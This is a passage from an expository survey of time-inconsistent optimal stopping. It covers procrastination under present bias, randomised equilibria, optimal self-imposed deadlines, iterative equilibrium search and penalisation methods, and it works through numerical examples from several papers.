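Unpleasant tasks also have an immediate cost and a later reward. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, study a person who can complete a task at any time for a fixed reward V, paid shortly afterwards. The required effort, e, fluctuates randomly without a trend. Their main numerical example has V = 10, β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and a volatility of 0.5. With no deadline, an unbiased person completes the task when e falls to 3.44.

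When the present lasts only an instant, a naive person never completes the task if it takes any effort. Completing it now is worth βV − e, which is less than the β(V − e) the person expects from leaving it to the next self. Naive households keep putting off the paperwork for refinancing in the same way.

Hyndman and Bisin state that a sophisticated person behaves like an unbiased one whose reward is βV instead of V. Under this rule, the person would complete the task when e falls to 2.75. But the rule is not an equilibrium. At e = 2, completing the task is worth 8 − 2 = 6 to the current self, while waiting an instant for the next self to complete it is worth 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. Each self would therefore leave the task to the next one. The same problem arises in the investment with a flow of income.

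The value function that they derive does describe an equilibrium if the selves can randomise. Suppose that below 2.75 the person completes the task with a constant probability per unit of time at each level of effort, given by

$$\frac{\gamma(\beta V-e)}{(1-\beta)\,e}.$$

The current self can then no longer rely on a successor to act immediately. At this rate of completion, the expected delay makes waiting as good as acting now, so no self gains by changing its behaviour. At e = 2 the rate is 1.5 a year, so the average delay is eight months if the effort required stays the same. Foresight helps here because the sophisticated person eventually does the task and the naive one does not, whereas it made things worse for Grenadier and Wang's one-off reward.

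Tan and colleagues consider only stopping rules that involve no randomisation, and they point out that allowing it might not always restore an equilibrium.

### Deadlines

When a task has a deadline, the self at the deadline cannot leave it to a later self. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, a naive person with an instantaneous present waits until the deadline and then completes the task if the effort e is at most βV, which is 8 in the example. An unbiased person accepts increasing effort as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for the task to become easier.

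Hyndman and Bisin find numerically that the highest effort at which a sophisticated person acts can fall as the deadline approaches. Just before the deadline, the current self expects the last self to act, so it waits. Earlier, waiting for the deadline means a longer delay and a greater risk that the task will become too hard, so the current self may act if the required effort e is low.

Hyndman and Bisin's calculations divide the available time into 1,440 steps. The resulting rule irregularly mixes effort levels at which the person acts with levels at which the person waits. The pattern becomes denser on a finer grid of effort levels. They conclude that it approaches a single threshold, but it might instead approximate randomisation, since a person whose effort level keeps moving between such narrow bands acts at some moments and not at others.

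They also ask whether people would choose an earlier deadline for themselves. An unbiased person never would, because a later deadline leaves every earlier option open. A naive person wouldn't either, because they expect to behave like an unbiased person from the next moment on. Hyndman and Bisin searched for the best deadline for sophisticated people under more than 11,000 combinations of parameters. It fell within the first twentieth of the available time in 43% of cases, and between then and the original deadline in fewer than 1%. In the rest, it was best to set no earlier deadline.

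Intermediate deadlines are rarely useful because sophisticated people complete most tasks either right away or at the last moment. A deadline in the middle of the period mainly makes the last-moment completions happen earlier. An immediate deadline prevents all delay but removes the chance that a hard task will become easier, so it is less attractive when the effort required is more volatile. Where a deadline helped, it raised the person's expected payoff by a median of 3.5%, and by more than 10% in the top tenth of cases.

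Experiments give mixed support for such deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin cite a 2002 study by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which many people set themselves binding deadlines and performed better as a result. A later study by Burger, Charness and Lynham found no improvement in performance. In their own experiment, Bisin and Hyndman found strong demand for deadlines, but the deadlines did not help people complete their tasks.

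Completion dates can help identify present bias. They are hard to use for distinguishing a sophisticated person from an unbiased one who values the reward less, unless the task has a deadline. In that case, the model predicts a spike of completions at the last moment, which is larger when the present is shorter.

### Finding an equilibrium by iteration

Smooth pasting starts from a guess about the form of the solution. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, start instead from any stopping policy, such as the one a naive person would follow, and improve it step by step. At each date and state, the self in control assumes that all its successors will follow the current policy. It then compares two payoffs:

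- the reward from stopping now;
- the expected discounted reward from continuing until the policy tells a successor to stop.

The new policy is to stop where the self values stopping more and to continue where it values continuing more. Where the two values are equal, the self has no reason to change, so the new policy keeps the old instruction. A policy that this procedure leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

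Each round adds a level of strategic reasoning. A naive person ignores how successors will behave, someone who has completed one round responds to naive successors, and so on. Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium under certain conditions. The main condition is decreasing impatience, which means that a person discounts a long delay no more heavily than its parts in succession. Discounting with a random present satisfies this condition.

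In the investment problem with a one-month present, the procedure converges to the threshold found earlier, 1.12 times the cost. Starting from Grenadier and Wang's naive threshold of 1.31 times the cost, successive rounds give 1.18, 1.14 and 1.13.

The starting point can affect the result. In one of Huang and Nguyen-Huu's examples, the managers of a company decide when to sell it. The price is the absolute value of a Brownian motion, and they discount a delay of s by 1/(1+s). At every moment, naive managers plan to wait for a price that starts at 1 and rises the longer they wait. But they measure the wait afresh from each moment, so they sell as soon as the price reaches 1. One round of reasoning lowers this threshold to 0.922, and further rounds leave it there. Smooth pasting gives a threshold of 0.946.

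Both thresholds are equilibria by Huang and Nguyen-Huu's definition, and so is every threshold between zero and 0.946. If all successors will sell at any price above a low threshold, a self who sees such a price cannot change the outcome by waiting, because a successor will sell an instant later for the same money. As Tan and colleagues note, selling immediately at every price is therefore always an equilibrium in this framework, so existence is guaranteed.

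Tan and colleagues use the short-interval test described earlier, under which waiting can make a difference. At a threshold below 0.946, the value of the company rises more steeply with price above the threshold than below it. A self at the threshold would gain by waiting briefly, because a rise in price would help it more than an equal fall would hurt, so the test rejects all the lower thresholds and leaves 0.946. The weaker definition guarantees that an equilibrium exists but accepts many implausible ones, while the stricter definition can exclude every rule.

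*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* presents the multiplicity of equilibria as an advantage, because the iteration takes each person from their own initial behaviour to a corresponding equilibrium. This requires people to reason in rounds and to start from a known policy. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) also studies a sequence of strategies of increasing order. It shows that the commitment problem at each step has a solution under decreasing impatience and some mild conditions.

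### Replacing a sudden stop with a high rate of stopping

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Local $W_p^{2,1}$ convergence of penalization for time-inconsistent stopping problems*, develop a different way to find equilibria that meet the stricter definition. A stopping rule is hard to compute partly because the boundary between waiting and stopping is itself unknown. They replace the sudden stop with a probability κ per unit of time that the process ends, which applies only where the agent wants to stop. The problem becomes a differential equation that holds everywhere, with an extra term

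$$\kappa\,\max\{\text{payoff from stopping}-V,\;0\}.$$

Here V is the value to the self in control. The term is zero where waiting is better and pulls V toward the payoff where stopping is better. The pull strengthens as κ rises.

This method of penalisation is standard for ordinary stopping problems. Convergence is harder to prove with time-inconsistency, because V may both rise and fall as κ increases and there may be several equilibria. Luo and Yu show that the limit solves the equations for an equilibrium stopping rule if V converges at each point, the solutions do not grow too fast as the state becomes large, and the stopping boundary and the process satisfy some regularity conditions.

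The convergence is local, meaning that it holds over any limited range of states. The investment problem shows why one cannot expect it to hold over all states at once. At high prices the investor wants to stop but must wait an average of 1/κ years, and so loses a small fraction of the payoff. Because the payoff has no upper limit, the loss in money has none either, however large κ is.

The theorem gives a new sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist, but one has to check it case by case. The theorem is consistent with the non-existence result, because the condition must fail in any problem without an equilibrium. Luo and Yu show that when the inconsistency comes only from discounting, the penalised equation also describes an equilibrium of the game in which agents choose a rate of stopping. This is not generally true for investors who dislike variance.
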